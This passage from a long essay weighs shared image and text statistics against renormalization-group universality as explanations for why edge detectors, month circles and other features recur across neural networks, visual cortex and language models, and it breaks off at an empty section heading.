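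The tammar wallaby, a marsupial, may be an exception. *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* reports an average pinwheel density of 2.62 in six wallabies, with a standard deviation of 0.40, which puts the average about three standard errors below π. If larger samples confirm this, the constant may hold only for placental mammals, and proponents of the model would have to explain what is different about the wallaby's cortex.

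Even a density of exactly π wouldn't be strong evidence for long-range interactions, because the calculation gives π for any map made of many waves of equal length running evenly in all directions with random phases, whatever produced them. Other properties of the layout therefore matter. According to *Coverage, continuity, and visual cortical architecture*, the arrangement of real pinwheels differs statistically from that in random orientation maps. The distances between neighbouring pinwheels also agree across species. The average distance from a pinwheel to its nearest neighbour was 0.357 column spacings in Ho and colleagues' mouse lemurs and 0.349 in their macaques, close to the average of 0.359 that Schottdorf and colleagues found in other species.

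### Layout and receptive fields

The pinwheel results are the best evidence so far that biological details can become irrelevant to a measurable property of V1, in this case the layout of the orientation map. But the model gives each point in the cortex only a preferred orientation and a strength of tuning. It has no variables for the number, length or phase of the stripes in a receptive field, so cortices with quite different receptive fields could have the same map.

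Rodents show that neurons can become tuned to edges without the long-range organization that produces pinwheels. Mice and rats have many orientation-tuned neurons, but they are scattered without any regular map. Small brains don't explain this. Schmidt and Wolf report in *Punctuated evolution of visual cortical circuits?* that the agouti, a very large rodent, also lacks periodic orientation columns, while the tiny mouse lemur has them.

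## Are the statistics of natural images themselves a fixed point?

Replacing each block of pixels in a photograph with its average coarse-grains the image into a smaller one, much as Kadanoff coarse-grained magnets by replacing blocks of spins with single spins. Zooming out with a camera has a similar effect. If the statistics of natural images stay the same under this operation, the fixed point may lie in the images instead of the learner. That would help explain why different learners encounter such similar data, but it is less clear whether it would also explain their filters.

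### Woodland photographs after averaging

Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, tested this with 70 photographs of a wood in New Jersey. Of these, 45 covered 15 degrees of visual angle and 25, taken with a longer lens, covered about 3 degrees. For each pixel they calculated the log-contrast

φ = ln(I/I₀)

where I is the light intensity and I₀ is a constant for each photograph that makes the average of φ zero. The power of the images at spatial frequency k, averaged over all orientations, was

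S(k) = A/k^(2−η)

where A is a constant and η = 0.19 ± 0.01. The formula held over a roughly 300-fold range of frequencies. Doubling the frequency always divides the power by about 3.5, so no frequency is special.

Ruderman and Bialek then averaged φ over blocks of N by N pixels, with N doubling from 1 to 32, and rescaled each set of averages to the same spread. The six histograms coincided and had much heavier tails than a Gaussian. Averages of 1,024 independent pixels would be very close to Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, so the pixels must be correlated over long distances. Spins at a critical point are also correlated over long distances, and the rescaled distribution of their block averages also stays the same and non-Gaussian as the blocks grow.

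In *The statistics of natural images*, Ruderman (1994) describes this as evidence for a "non-Gaussian scaling fixed point". That claim depends on the histograms, because a power spectrum can't show whether images are Gaussian.

Other measurements fit the idea less well. For perfectly scale-invariant images, the spectrum implies that the spread of the block averages shrinks as N^(−η/2), to 72% of its original value at N = 32. Ruderman measured a decline closer to N^(−0.2), which gives 50%. Independent pixels would give 3%. Ruderman called the discrepancy a mystery and suggested that the two calculations might combine orientations differently. The correlation between two pixels followed a power law only up to about 20 pixels and fell exponentially beyond that.

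The exponent varies between environments too. Ruderman found η ≈ −0.3 for photographs of beaches. Woods and beaches would therefore have to belong to different universality classes, even though both have power-law spectra.

### Object sizes and edges

In a later paper, Ruderman turned every pixel with φ above zero white and every other pixel black. This drastic change moved η only from 0.19 to 0.20. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) cites the result to show how robust the statistics are. The result also resembles the effect of an irrelevant perturbation.

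But Gaussian noise would pass the same test. If two Gaussian pixels have a correlation of c, their black-and-white versions have a correlation of (2/π) arcsin c. Correlations of 0.5 and 0.25 become 0.33 and 0.16, so correlations fall with distance at almost the same rate as before. We therefore can't infer anything about edges from the robustness of the exponent.

Ruderman explained the scaling with a model that produces dead-leaves images, like those on which Baradad and colleagues trained networks. In Ruderman's version, the leaves are cardboard cut-outs of random shapes, sizes and shades of grey. Consider two points a distance x apart, and the uppermost cut-out that covers at least one of them. If it covers both, they belong to the same object. The probability of this is

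P_same(x) = p₂(x)/[p₁(x) + p₂(x)]

where p₂ is the probability that a newly dropped cut-out covers both points and p₁ is the probability that it covers exactly one. Different cut-outs have independent shades, so the correlation between the points is proportional to P_same.

Now suppose that the cut-outs are discs, and that the probability of a diameter s is proportional to s^(−3−η). A disc covers a given point with a probability proportional to s², and it can cover both points only if s is greater than x. So p₂ is roughly proportional to

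∫ s² · s^(−3−η) ds = x^(−η)/η

where the integral runs from x to infinity. If x is much larger than the smallest discs, p₁ hardly depends on it. The correlation therefore falls as x^(−η), which corresponds to a spectrum of 1/k^(2−η). In a photograph, an object's apparent size depends on both its real size and its distance from the camera, so the exponent reflects the distribution of both.

An older explanation attributed the spectrum to edges, because a single sharp edge has a 1/k² spectrum. In an earlier version of their paper, Batterman and Woodward quote Ruderman's objection that the distribution of transitions between objects matters, not their sharpness. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese, 2012) recounts the dispute that followed. One group simulated images whose object sizes did not follow a power law, found nearly power-law spectra anyway, and again credited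 occlusion. Later simulations with partly transparent objects settled the matter in Ruderman's favour.

Zylberberg and colleagues then derived the effect of transparency mathematically. In their model, a new disc with shade b and transparency a changes the brightness I of each point it covers to

(1 − a)b + aI

If the disc sizes follow a power law, making the discs transparent multiplies the correlation between distant points by a constant but doesn't change the exponent. Opaque discs that are all 25 pixels wide have sharp edges everywhere, but their spectrum has ripples. Sharp edges are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a power law.

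### Does zooming out erase the differences?

Universality requires that other distributions of images also flow towards the fixed point. Ruderman and Bialek tested only whether the statistics of their photographs stayed the same, but the disc model gives some idea of what happens to different starting distributions.

Changing the transparency of the discs is one way to vary them. At a = 0.75, the images begin to look like Gaussian noise, although the exponent is the same as for opaque discs. Zylberberg and colleagues also calculated a higher-order statistic, the correlation among four points, for points on a line and at the corners of a square. It falls with distance at the same rate as the correlation between two points, but transparency multiplies it by a different constant.

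If every disc has the same transparency a, their formulas imply that the four-point correlation divided by the square of the two-point correlation is proportional to 1 − a. At every distance well above the size of the smallest disc, this ratio is a quarter as large for a = 0.75 as for opaque discs. Zooming out therefore doesn't make images of transparent discs more like images of opaque ones. In RG terms, transparency acts like a marginal perturbation, whereas universality would require it to be irrelevant.

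The distribution of sizes matters even more. A different power law for the sizes produces a different η, which coarse-graining preserves. If all the discs are the same size, blocks much larger than a disc average over many nearly independent shades, so the images approach unstructured Gaussian noise. In this model, the scale invariance of natural images has to be present in the disc sizes from the start, because coarse-graining doesn't create it.

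### Power laws in image datasets

Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, looked for a similar regularity in the images that researchers use to train networks. They studied handwritten digits, clothing, faces and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. For each dataset they calculated the covariance matrix of the pixels and ranked its eigenvalues, which are the variances of the principal components. From about the tenth onwards, the eigenvalues followed

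λᵢ ∝ i^(−1−α)

where i is the rank and α was between 0 and ½. For noise without correlations, α is about −1 and the eigenvalues are nearly equal. When Levi and Oz added increasing amounts of noise to the clothing images, α moved smoothly from about ¼ to −1.

Batterman and Woodward say that this corresponds precisely to Ruderman's result, because neither power law singles out a scale. But the exponents differ. In two dimensions, the number of waves with frequencies below k grows as k², so a wave's rank is proportional to k². Ruderman and Bialek's spectrum would therefore give α = −η/2, or about −0.1, whereas the clothing images' value of ¼ corresponds to a steeper spectrum of about 1/k^2.5. The conversion is only approximate for datasets in which objects tend to be centred, but it suggests that the datasets share the power-law form and have different exponents.

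Levi and Oz also use "universality" in a more specific sense, from random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries. For each pair of successive gaps between eigenvalues, they divided the smaller gap by the larger. The average ratio for the image datasets was close to 0.536, the value for a standard class of random matrices. But Gaussian noise gave this value too, whether or not its pixels were correlated, so membership of this class can't explain why learners develop edge detectors.

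The power law isn't specific to scenes with objects either. In *The Universal Statistical Structure and Scaling Laws of Chaos and Turbulence* (2023), Levi and Oz report that data from turbulent fluids follow a single power law in the main part of the spectrum.

Levi and Oz acknowledge that their analysis ignores spatial information. If we scramble the pixels of every photograph in the same way, the eigenvalues and α stay the same, but the photographs no longer contain objects or edges.

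### From dataset statistics to successful networks

Batterman and Woodward want to explain why networks classify new images correctly even though they have enough parameters to memorize the training set. The form of classical statistical learning theory they criticize bounds the expected error without restricting the distribution of the data, and these bounds are too loose to be informative for very flexible networks. They argue that the missing part of the explanation is the structure of real images, which have smooth regions, abrupt changes at object boundaries, scale invariance and higher-order correlations.

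They support this with networks that memorize random labels. The same networks classify new images correctly after training on real labels, so the difference must come from the data. This is a good argument that the data matter, but it doesn't show that scale invariance or higher-order correlations among pixels are responsible, because randomizing the labels leaves the photographs unchanged. Chowers and Weiss found that randomizing them often makes little difference to the first layer.

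Batterman and Woodward also cite studies in which networks do worse than decision-tree methods on tables of data, which lack the local correlations and smooth regions of images. That comparison does change the inputs, but it changes too many of their properties at once to show which one matters.

Batterman and Woodward's case for higher-order correlations starts from an analogy with materials. A block might be made of alternating layers of a good and a poor conductor of heat, in equal amounts, with diffusivities of 9 and 1. Its effective diffusivity is 5, the arithmetic mean, for heat flowing along the layers, and 1.8, the harmonic mean, for heat flowing across them. The result therefore depends on how the materials are arranged as well as on their proportions. Batterman and Woodward suggest that a network likewise gets from pixels to a label such as "dog" by using correlations at intermediate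 scales.

They and the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch calculated correlations among pairs and triples of pixels in black-and-white images of handwritten digits. Digits such as 4 and 7 look more distinct in the plots for triples than in those for pairs. A classifier could plausibly use these higher-order correlations, but the comparison is visual and doesn't measure accuracy.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, whose work Batterman and Woodward discuss in detail, found evidence that networks use these correlations. Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on copies of CIFAR that kept the original means and covariances and included progressively more of the higher-order statistics. The results suggest that networks learn to use means and covariances first and higher-order statistics later. Ingrosso and Goldt found similar stages when they trained networks on artificial images.

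Batterman and Woodward are also mistaken to infer that networks need statistics beyond means and covariances because real datasets differ from uncorrelated Gaussian noise. Levi and Oz reproduced the eigenvalue spectra with *correlated* Gaussian data, which are completely described by their means and covariances. The power law is therefore not evidence of higher-order structure, although Ruderman and Bialek's histograms are, since they are clearly not Gaussian.

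Although Batterman is a leading defender of renormalization-group explanations in the philosophy of physics, this argument locates the universality in the datasets and assumes that networks can detect what the datasets have in common. It doesn't rely on differences between networks disappearing under a renormalization-group flow, so it is much closer to the shared-statistics explanation.

### Sizes, positions and orientations

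Scale invariance can explain why filters come in several sizes. If zooming doesn't change image statistics, and the learner's objective doesn't favour a particular size, a filter and an enlarged copy of it are equally useful. Olshausen and Field's sparse-coding functions did cover several scales. Small filters should be more common, because covering the same area with filters half as wide takes four times as many. In a complete set, about three-quarters would then belong to the finest octave. This may partly explain why van Hateren and van der Schaaf's ICA filters were mostly tuned to high frequencies, although the proportion was higher than three-quarters, at nearly all of them.

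But the argument works equally well for filters of any shape. Round filters and waves that fill the whole patch can also come in every size. Other symmetries have the same limitation. If image statistics were the same at every angle, rotated copies of an oriented filter would be as good as the original, but a round filter, which looks the same after any rotation, would also fit the symmetry. Symmetry can explain why a family of filters covers many sizes, positions and angles, but not why its members are localized and oriented.

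Scale invariance is neither sufficient nor necessary for learning localized filters. Gaussian noise can have the same 1/k^(2−η) spectrum as photographs of woods, and its histograms also coincide after averaging and rescaling, so it too is at a fixed point of coarse-graining, though a Gaussian one. Yet it contains no edges and gives ICA no basis for choosing a rotation. Ingrosso and Goldt's network likewise learned only waves from Gaussian images. It did learn localized filters from sharp-edged images, even though the correlations in those images had a fixed range and so were not scale-invariant.

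Natural images may be at a non-Gaussian fixed point whose higher-order structure includes edges. In that case, the edges explain the filters, and scale invariance adds only that edges occur at every size. The heavy-tailed histograms don't favour oriented filters either. Ruderman found similar tails for nearly every local filter that ignores uniform brightness, including both Gabor filters and round centre-surround filters.

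Ruderman attributed the tails to variations in local contrast, which Eichhorn and colleagues' direction-free model can describe without oriented filters. When he subtracted the local average from each pixel and divided by the local standard deviation, both measured over blocks of 5 by 5 pixels, the histogram became almost Gaussian. The processed photograph looked much like noise, but some object borders were still visible. The arrangement of borders is a different kind of higher-order structure, which a histogram of single pixels doesn't capture.

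Zylberberg and colleagues' discs would allow a direct test, because transparency weakens the edges without changing the exponent. One could train the same ICA or sparse-coding algorithm on opaque discs and on increasingly transparent ones. The filters should stay the same if scale invariance determines their shape. If edges do, the filters should become less consistent between training runs as the images approach Gaussian noise.

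## Does the explanation carry over to deeper layers and to language models?

The first layer of an image classifier is a special case, because it always receives pixels in the same arrangement. A deeper layer receives the outputs of whatever units the layer below learned, so two networks could differ more with every layer. Language models receive text instead of images. If shared statistics explain convergence in these cases too, it should be possible to identify those statistics and what they determine.

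### Matching units one by one

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks on ImageNet, all with nearly the same design as AlexNet but with different random starting weights. Each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images correctly. Li and colleagues then recorded every unit's output on these images and correlated each unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another.

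Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways. Semi-matching pairs each unit in the first network with the unit in the second that it correlates with most, even if several units share a partner. Matching allows each unit only one partner and maximizes the sum of the correlations. If units A and B in one network have correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with unit C in the other, and both have a correlation of 0.1 with unit D, semi-matching pairs both A and B with C. Matching pairs A with C and B with D, even though B and D are almost uncorrelated. Li and colleagues think such poor matches often occur because networks use different numbers of units for the same patterns, such as six units for faces in one network and five in another.

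The share of units in the first network without any counterpart above a correlation of 0.5 depended strongly on the layer:

| Convolutional layer | Units | No counterpart above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Recurring features included edge detectors at particular angles and blobs of colour. Li and colleagues interpret the poorly matched units as rarer features that a network doesn't always learn. Mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear relationships, gave similar results.

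Even the shared edge detectors weren't equally prominent in every network. Although all four networks had learned from the same photographs, the most active edge filter was horizontal in two of them and vertical in the other two. The images seem to constrain which filters a network learns more than how active each one is.

When a unit has no counterpart in the other network, that network may still carry the same information spread over several units. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit's output from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that favoured using only a few of them. An average of 4.7 units per prediction in the first layer and 2.5 in the second gave a good balance between accuracy and simplicity. From the third layer on, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the features differed or the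 fitting had failed.

The nonlinearity may be part of the reason the deeper layers matched less well. Li and colleagues compared outputs after the nonlinearity, and Thobani and colleagues' linear maps, though accurate elsewhere, were least accurate at that same point. The deeper layers may therefore have contained much the same information, divided differently among the units.

### Spatial patterns and channels

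A filter in a deeper layer combines many input channels, using a separate small grid of weights for each. A layer with 64 input channels and 128 output channels has 8,192 of these grids. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, separated the spatial patterns that the grids share from the way the layer mixes its channels.

For the spatial part, Guth and Ménard calculated the covariance of the weights across all the grids in a layer and found its eigenvectors. From the second layer of VGG11 onwards, the leading eigenvectors looked nearly the same in every layer. They also looked similar for grids 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and, with slight distortions, for random labels. When Guth and Ménard fixed the spatial grids to five of these eigenvectors and their negatives, so that the network learned only how to mix channels, it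 kept most of its accuracy.

This regularity is striking, but it concerns only the covariance of the weights, which doesn't determine the individual filters. Weak conditions may also be enough to produce it. As with image patches, any covariance that depends only on the separation between positions has waves as its eigenvectors, and smooth weights on a small grid may limit the eigenvectors to similarly few forms. Guth and Ménard found that the layers differed mainly in the eigenvalues.

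Comparing the channels is harder because each network has its own units in the layer below. If φ(x) and φ′(x) are the outputs of that layer in two networks for image x, Guth and Ménard look for the rotation A that minimizes the average of

‖Aφ(x) − φ′(x)‖²

A set of channel weights w in the first network then corresponds to Aw in the second. After this alignment, they estimate the covariance matrices C₁ and C₂ of the learned weights, removing the part due to random initialization, and calculate

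cos θ = ‖C₁^½ C₂^½‖₁ / √(tr C₁ · tr C₂)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of a matrix's singular values and tr is the sum of its diagonal entries. Identical matrices score 1. But if C₁ has variances of 4 and 1 along two axes and C₂ has variances of 1 and 4, the score is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/5 = 0.8, even though their main directions are perpendicular. Guth and Ménard therefore rescale the measure. Zero is now the score for a random rotation of C₁, and 1 is the score for a fresh sample of weights with the same covariance as C₁.

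Two networks trained on ImageNet from different starting weights had similar encodings by this measure, and their similarity serves as a baseline. Networks trained on different image sets, including two sets of 100 ImageNet classes with none in common, also had similar encodings in the earlier layers, but the similarity decreased with depth.

Changing the labels had a much larger effect. Networks trained on true labels had a similarity of only about 0.2 to those trained on random labels, whereas two networks trained on different random labels were highly similar up to the fifth layer. So although labels hardly affect the first layer's energy profile, they do affect how networks combine channels, and the images alone explain less of what a network learns. Guth and Ménard trained the randomly labelled networks on flipped and shifted copies of the photographs, so both had to learn to ignore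 the same changes, which may have contributed to their similarity.

Guth and Ménard suggest grouping datasets into "universality classes" by how similar the weights learned from them are. These classes would be defined by a similarity score rather than the renormalization-group flow used in physics, so they could describe which datasets lead to similar weights but not explain why.

### The months on a circle

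Language models represent each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, or equivalently, a point in a high-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers have found that the months of the year lie on a circle in this space, in calendar order, and that historical years lie along a curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived these shapes from how often words occur near each other.

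Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur near each other, which in their Wikipedia experiments meant within 16 words. They define

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

Mᵢⱼ is zero if words i and j occur independently and positive if they occur together more often than independence predicts. It is close to their pointwise mutual information, log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ). Simple word-embedding methods such as word2vec, which learn only from such pairs, approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of M. Each eigenvector, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue's magnitude, gives one coordinate of every word's embedding.

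Karkada and colleagues assume that Mᵢⱼ for two months depends only on the time between them, so that January and March have the same value as June and August. The months then satisfy the same condition as pixels whose covariance depends only on their separation, and the eigenvectors are again waves. For a wave with n cycles per year, the eigenvalue is

λₙ = Σ m(d) · cos(2πnd/12)

where m(d) is the entry for two months d apart and the sum runs over the 12 possible shifts around the calendar. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency share an eigenvalue, so they come in pairs.

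Suppose that m is 1 for a month with itself and halves with every additional month of separation, down to 1/64 for months half a year apart. The eigenvalues are then 1.98 for one cycle per year, 0.98 for two and 0.61 for three. There is also a constant eigenvector, but it shifts all the months equally and doesn't affect their arrangement. The two most important remaining coordinates of month x, from 1 to 12, are

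√(λ₁/6) · cos(2πx/12) and √(λ₁/6) · sin(2πx/12)

The months therefore lie at equal intervals on a circle of radius 0.575. In the next pair of coordinates, they go around a circle of radius 0.405 twice a year, so January and July coincide. In this example, the first pair accounts for 44% of the variation among the months and the second for 22%, so a two-dimensional plot shows a circle and a third dimension adds ripples.

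Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve instead of a circle. For US states, whose locations vary in two dimensions, it gives patterns that change gradually across the map.

### Tests in embeddings and language models

In 3.37 million Wikipedia articles, co-occurrence between months depended mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and fell roughly exponentially with that distance. The months formed the predicted circle in word embeddings trained on these articles. Karkada and colleagues left out "May" when they chose the axes, because its use as a verb distorts its position. The curve of historical years had kinks at the two world wars, because the many articles about the wars break the symmetry between years.

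The same shapes appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. When Karkada and colleagues gave it the words "The month of the year is" followed by a month, its internal representations of the months formed a circle. May was in its proper place because the context made clear that the word meant the month. They also found the gradual geographical patterns for US states in both Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns texts into vectors. In Gemma 2 2B they had to skip the strongest pattern, which reflected whether the model split a state's name into two tokens, its units of text.

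The theory generally predicts the waves' frequencies and relative sizes well, but not their overall scale. Strictly, it applies only to word embeddings. A large language model also learns from word order and longer contexts, so the match in Gemma 2 2B makes it plausible that pairwise statistics shape the model's representations, but doesn't show that they are the only cause.

In another experiment, Karkada and colleagues erased all the information about how often months occur with other months by setting those entries of M to zero. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the correct order, which at first seems to contradict the theory.

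The reason is that many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more often with December than with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. In Karkada and colleagues' model, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Erasing the 144 entries for pairs of months changes the matrix by a fixed amount, so the effect on the leading eigenvectors becomes negligible as the vocabulary grows.

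This detail becomes unimportant because the data are redundant, so the explanation doesn't require coarse-graining the theory or finding an RG fixed point.

### Why pairwise statistics are enough for months but not for edges

For images, waves were the wrong answer, since V1's filters look nothing like them. For months, they are the right one.

Pairwise statistics can completely determine a circle, because a circle is a pattern of distances among points, and rotating the axes of the space leaves those distances unchanged. But these statistics don't determine the rotation, which an edge detector depends on. Which individual unit in a language model responds to December would also depend on the rotation.

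The two symmetries also have different origins. Translating an image moves it across the pixel grid, which is part of the input. The months are symmetric under shifts in the time of year, a variable that never appears in the text as a coordinate. The model recovers the time of year only because it affects the use of so many words.

### Do vision and language models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that increasingly capable vision and language models approach a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains that their theory assumes images and texts are each a one-to-one record of the same underlying events, which would make the pointwise mutual information between events identical in both. This is a shared-statistics explanation, and it relies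 on nearly the same statistic as Karkada and colleagues' theory.

Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar images and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. The score is the share of those ten images whose captions were also among the ten chosen, which would be about 0.01 by chance. Better language models scored higher.

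*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most damaging measurement. For one pairing of a vision model with a language model, the score fell from 0.135 when the neighbours came from the original 1,024 samples to 0.008 when they came from 15 million. Pairs of two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of its size. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently. They also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on reasoning benchmarks.

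*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) makes the best case that the trend continues. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was only 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions, but 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after another model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length isn't the main reason for the difference. But the paper used 1,024 samples and ten neighbours, so it doesn't answer Koepke and colleagues' objection about fine detail. Even the better pairs of vision and language models scored well below pairs of the same kind of model, which scored about 0.5.

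The apparent convergence also depends on how similarity is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffled the pairing of images and captions to measure how high each similarity score would be by chance. After correcting for this, they found that the correlation between a language model's ability and a common measure of global similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared the shortest network of links that connects all the samples in each model. They found that the pattern of links also converges, even over the whole collection, but the distances between samples converge much less.

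There is good evidence that vision and language models increasingly represent the same things as broadly alike. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that these shared distinctions also match human judgements. This resemblance is much looser than the one between two edge detectors, which is roughly what one would expect, since images and captions record overlapping but different information.

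### Data, large numbers and training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, attribute similar representations to different causes in different settings. For networks with random, untrained features, the cause is the law of large numbers. Suppose each unit multiplies an image by random Gaussian weights and replaces negative results with zero. We can measure the similarity of two images by multiplying each unit's responses to them and averaging over the units. For an image of unit length compared with itself, the expected similarity is 0.5, with a typical error of 0.11 for 100 units and 0.011 for 10,000. Two very wide networks therefore give nearly the same similarities between images, although no unit in one has a counterpart in the other.

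Simon et al. cite Ziyin and Chuang's proof that SGD aligns representations in deep linear networks. For more varied networks, they think convergence may ultimately come from common structure in the data, citing Huh et al. and Karkada et al. They add that the extent of the convergence is not fully known.

These causes can act together, but they explain different things. Large numbers and SGD noise can lead different networks to represent similarities between inputs in the same way, but specific features, such as a calendar or an edge, have to come from the data. Simon and colleagues mention the renormalization group only in a footnote, as an analogy alongside convergent evolution.

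### Recognizable features and the rest

People who look through hundreds of units are likely to remember the edge detectors, curves and circles and forget the units they can't describe. This could make features seem more universal than they are. If two networks each had 100 features but shared only the 10 that people recognize, a catalogue of recognizable features would show perfect agreement.

Li and colleagues' fourth layer shows how easily this could happen. Only 8% of its 384 units had a counterpart above 0.5, but those 30 or so units are more than enough to fill a page with convincing pairs. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by counting every unit and showing the worst matches next to the best.

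The months may be another case of selection. Interpretability researchers had already noticed the circle when Karkada and colleagues set out to explain it, and months, years and states, unlike most words, have known positions that a theory can be checked against. Their theory covers concepts that vary continuously, and they note that the geometry of hierarchical concepts, such as kinds of animals, remains unexplained.

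Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score, which is also a form of selection. A 32-layer language model and a 24-layer vision model have 768 pairs of layers. If the scores were independent and Gaussian, the best would be about three standard deviations above the average by chance. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours deeper models. Gröger and colleagues correct for it by choosing the best pair in the shuffled data too.

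Even when every unit is counted, the result depends on what qualifies as a match. Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since a linear prediction from a unit with that correlation explains only a quarter of the variance. But one-to-one counts also miss any feature that is represented by a single unit in one network and by several in the other. The 8% figure could therefore be too high or too low, but the decline from 83% in the first layer is large enough that first-layer filters are a poor guide to how closely individual units match deeper in a network.

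## Are the two explanations rivals?

Networks agree most closely in the first layer, so that is the best place to ask whether the two explanations exclude each other. Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about fluids and magnets since 2014. One side explains the systems' shared behaviour by what they have in common, while the other holds that an explanation must also show why their differences don't matter.

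### Explaining why details don't matter

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, start from models that give the right answer although they look nothing like what they model. Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a computer model of a fluid. Particles move on a hexagonal grid, each in one of six directions. At every tick a particle moves one step, and if several collide with zero total momentum, each turns by 60 degrees. Real liquids don't work like this, but averaged over thousands of particles and steps, the motion closely resembles that of real fluids, including the parabolic profile of flow through a pipe.

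The obvious explanation is that the lattice gas model shares three features with water: particles affect only their neighbours, the number of particles and their total momentum are conserved, and no direction is special at large scales. Batterman and Rice think this doesn't explain why these features are necessary, why the other details are irrelevant, or why such different fluids share them. They use RG to answer these questions. Coarse-graining removes the details that distinguish the lattice gas from water, both flow to the same fixed point, and the features that remain are the ones that matter.

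They treat a biological argument in the same way. In 1930 Ronald Fisher explained why so many species have about as many males as females. If males are rare, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female. Parents who tend to have sons then get more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer rare. The same happens in reverse if females are rare. At equilibrium, parents as a whole spend equal resources on sons and daughters, so

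share of daughters = C_M / (C_M + C_F)

where C_M and C_F are the average costs of raising a son and a daughter. Equal costs give one half. If a son cost twice as much, two-thirds of the offspring would be daughters. The formula contains nothing about a species' anatomy or diet, which is why it can apply to both sheep and mule deer.

Fisher's argument finds an equilibrium of natural selection and involves no coarse-graining. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, points out that biological cases need some mathematical method other than RG, and that Batterman and Rice don't say what it is. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* extends the idea to models across many scales and fields whose causes and mechanisms differ drastically from those of the real systems.

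If Fisher's argument belongs in this category, so does sparse coding. Olshausen and Field's algorithm greatly simplifies the visual cortex, leaving out impulses and cortical layers, yet it still produces roughly the right filters. On this broad reading, the shared-statistics explanation is already a minimal-model explanation. The two explanations are then no longer rivals, but only because "universality" now covers any result that survives changes of detail, whether or not anything flows to an RG fixed point.

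### Lange's reply

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, made three objections to Batterman and Rice's account. First, the lattice gas and water belong to the same universality class, so membership can't be why the lattice gas explains water and not the other way round. Second, flowing to the same fixed point is a feature the systems have in common, so the account may turn into the kind of common-features account that Batterman and Rice reject. Third, an explanation isn't incomplete just because it raises a further question. A symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody has explained why the fluid has that symmetry.

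A later defence of Batterman and Rice, *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that they want to explain a pattern across many systems, not the behaviour of water in particular. The lattice gas doesn't explain water, so no asymmetry needs explaining. The further questions must also be answered, because until someone shows that the differences are irrelevant, the success of the lattice gas could be a coincidence. The paper accepts that the shared fixed point can be called a common feature, but argues that citing it explains little without an account of how coarse-graining removes everything else.

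Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, accepts that a good model keeps the important features and drops the rest, and asks "why are those the features that are important". Povich doubts that RG can answer this. He argues that RG shows that the details are irrelevant, but not why. It also doesn't explain why water has no preferred direction while many liquid crystals do; explaining that difference requires looking at the crystals' rod-shaped molecules. Povich therefore treats RG as a way of discovering which common features matter, and thinks the explanation lies in the features themselves.

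The same dispute applies to filters. The shared-statistics explanation cites what V1 and AlexNet have in common, so Batterman's question is a fair challenge to it. The two systems also share a layered structure and many units, and we can't tell from a list of similarities which ones produce edge detectors. But there are other ways to find out besides RG. Ingrosso and Goldt, for example, compared sharp-edged images with Gaussian ones and identified a feature that matters. Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, makes the same point about physics, arguing that the logic of explanations of universality doesn't require the mathematics of RG in particular.

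### Dolphins, ichthyosaurs and squid

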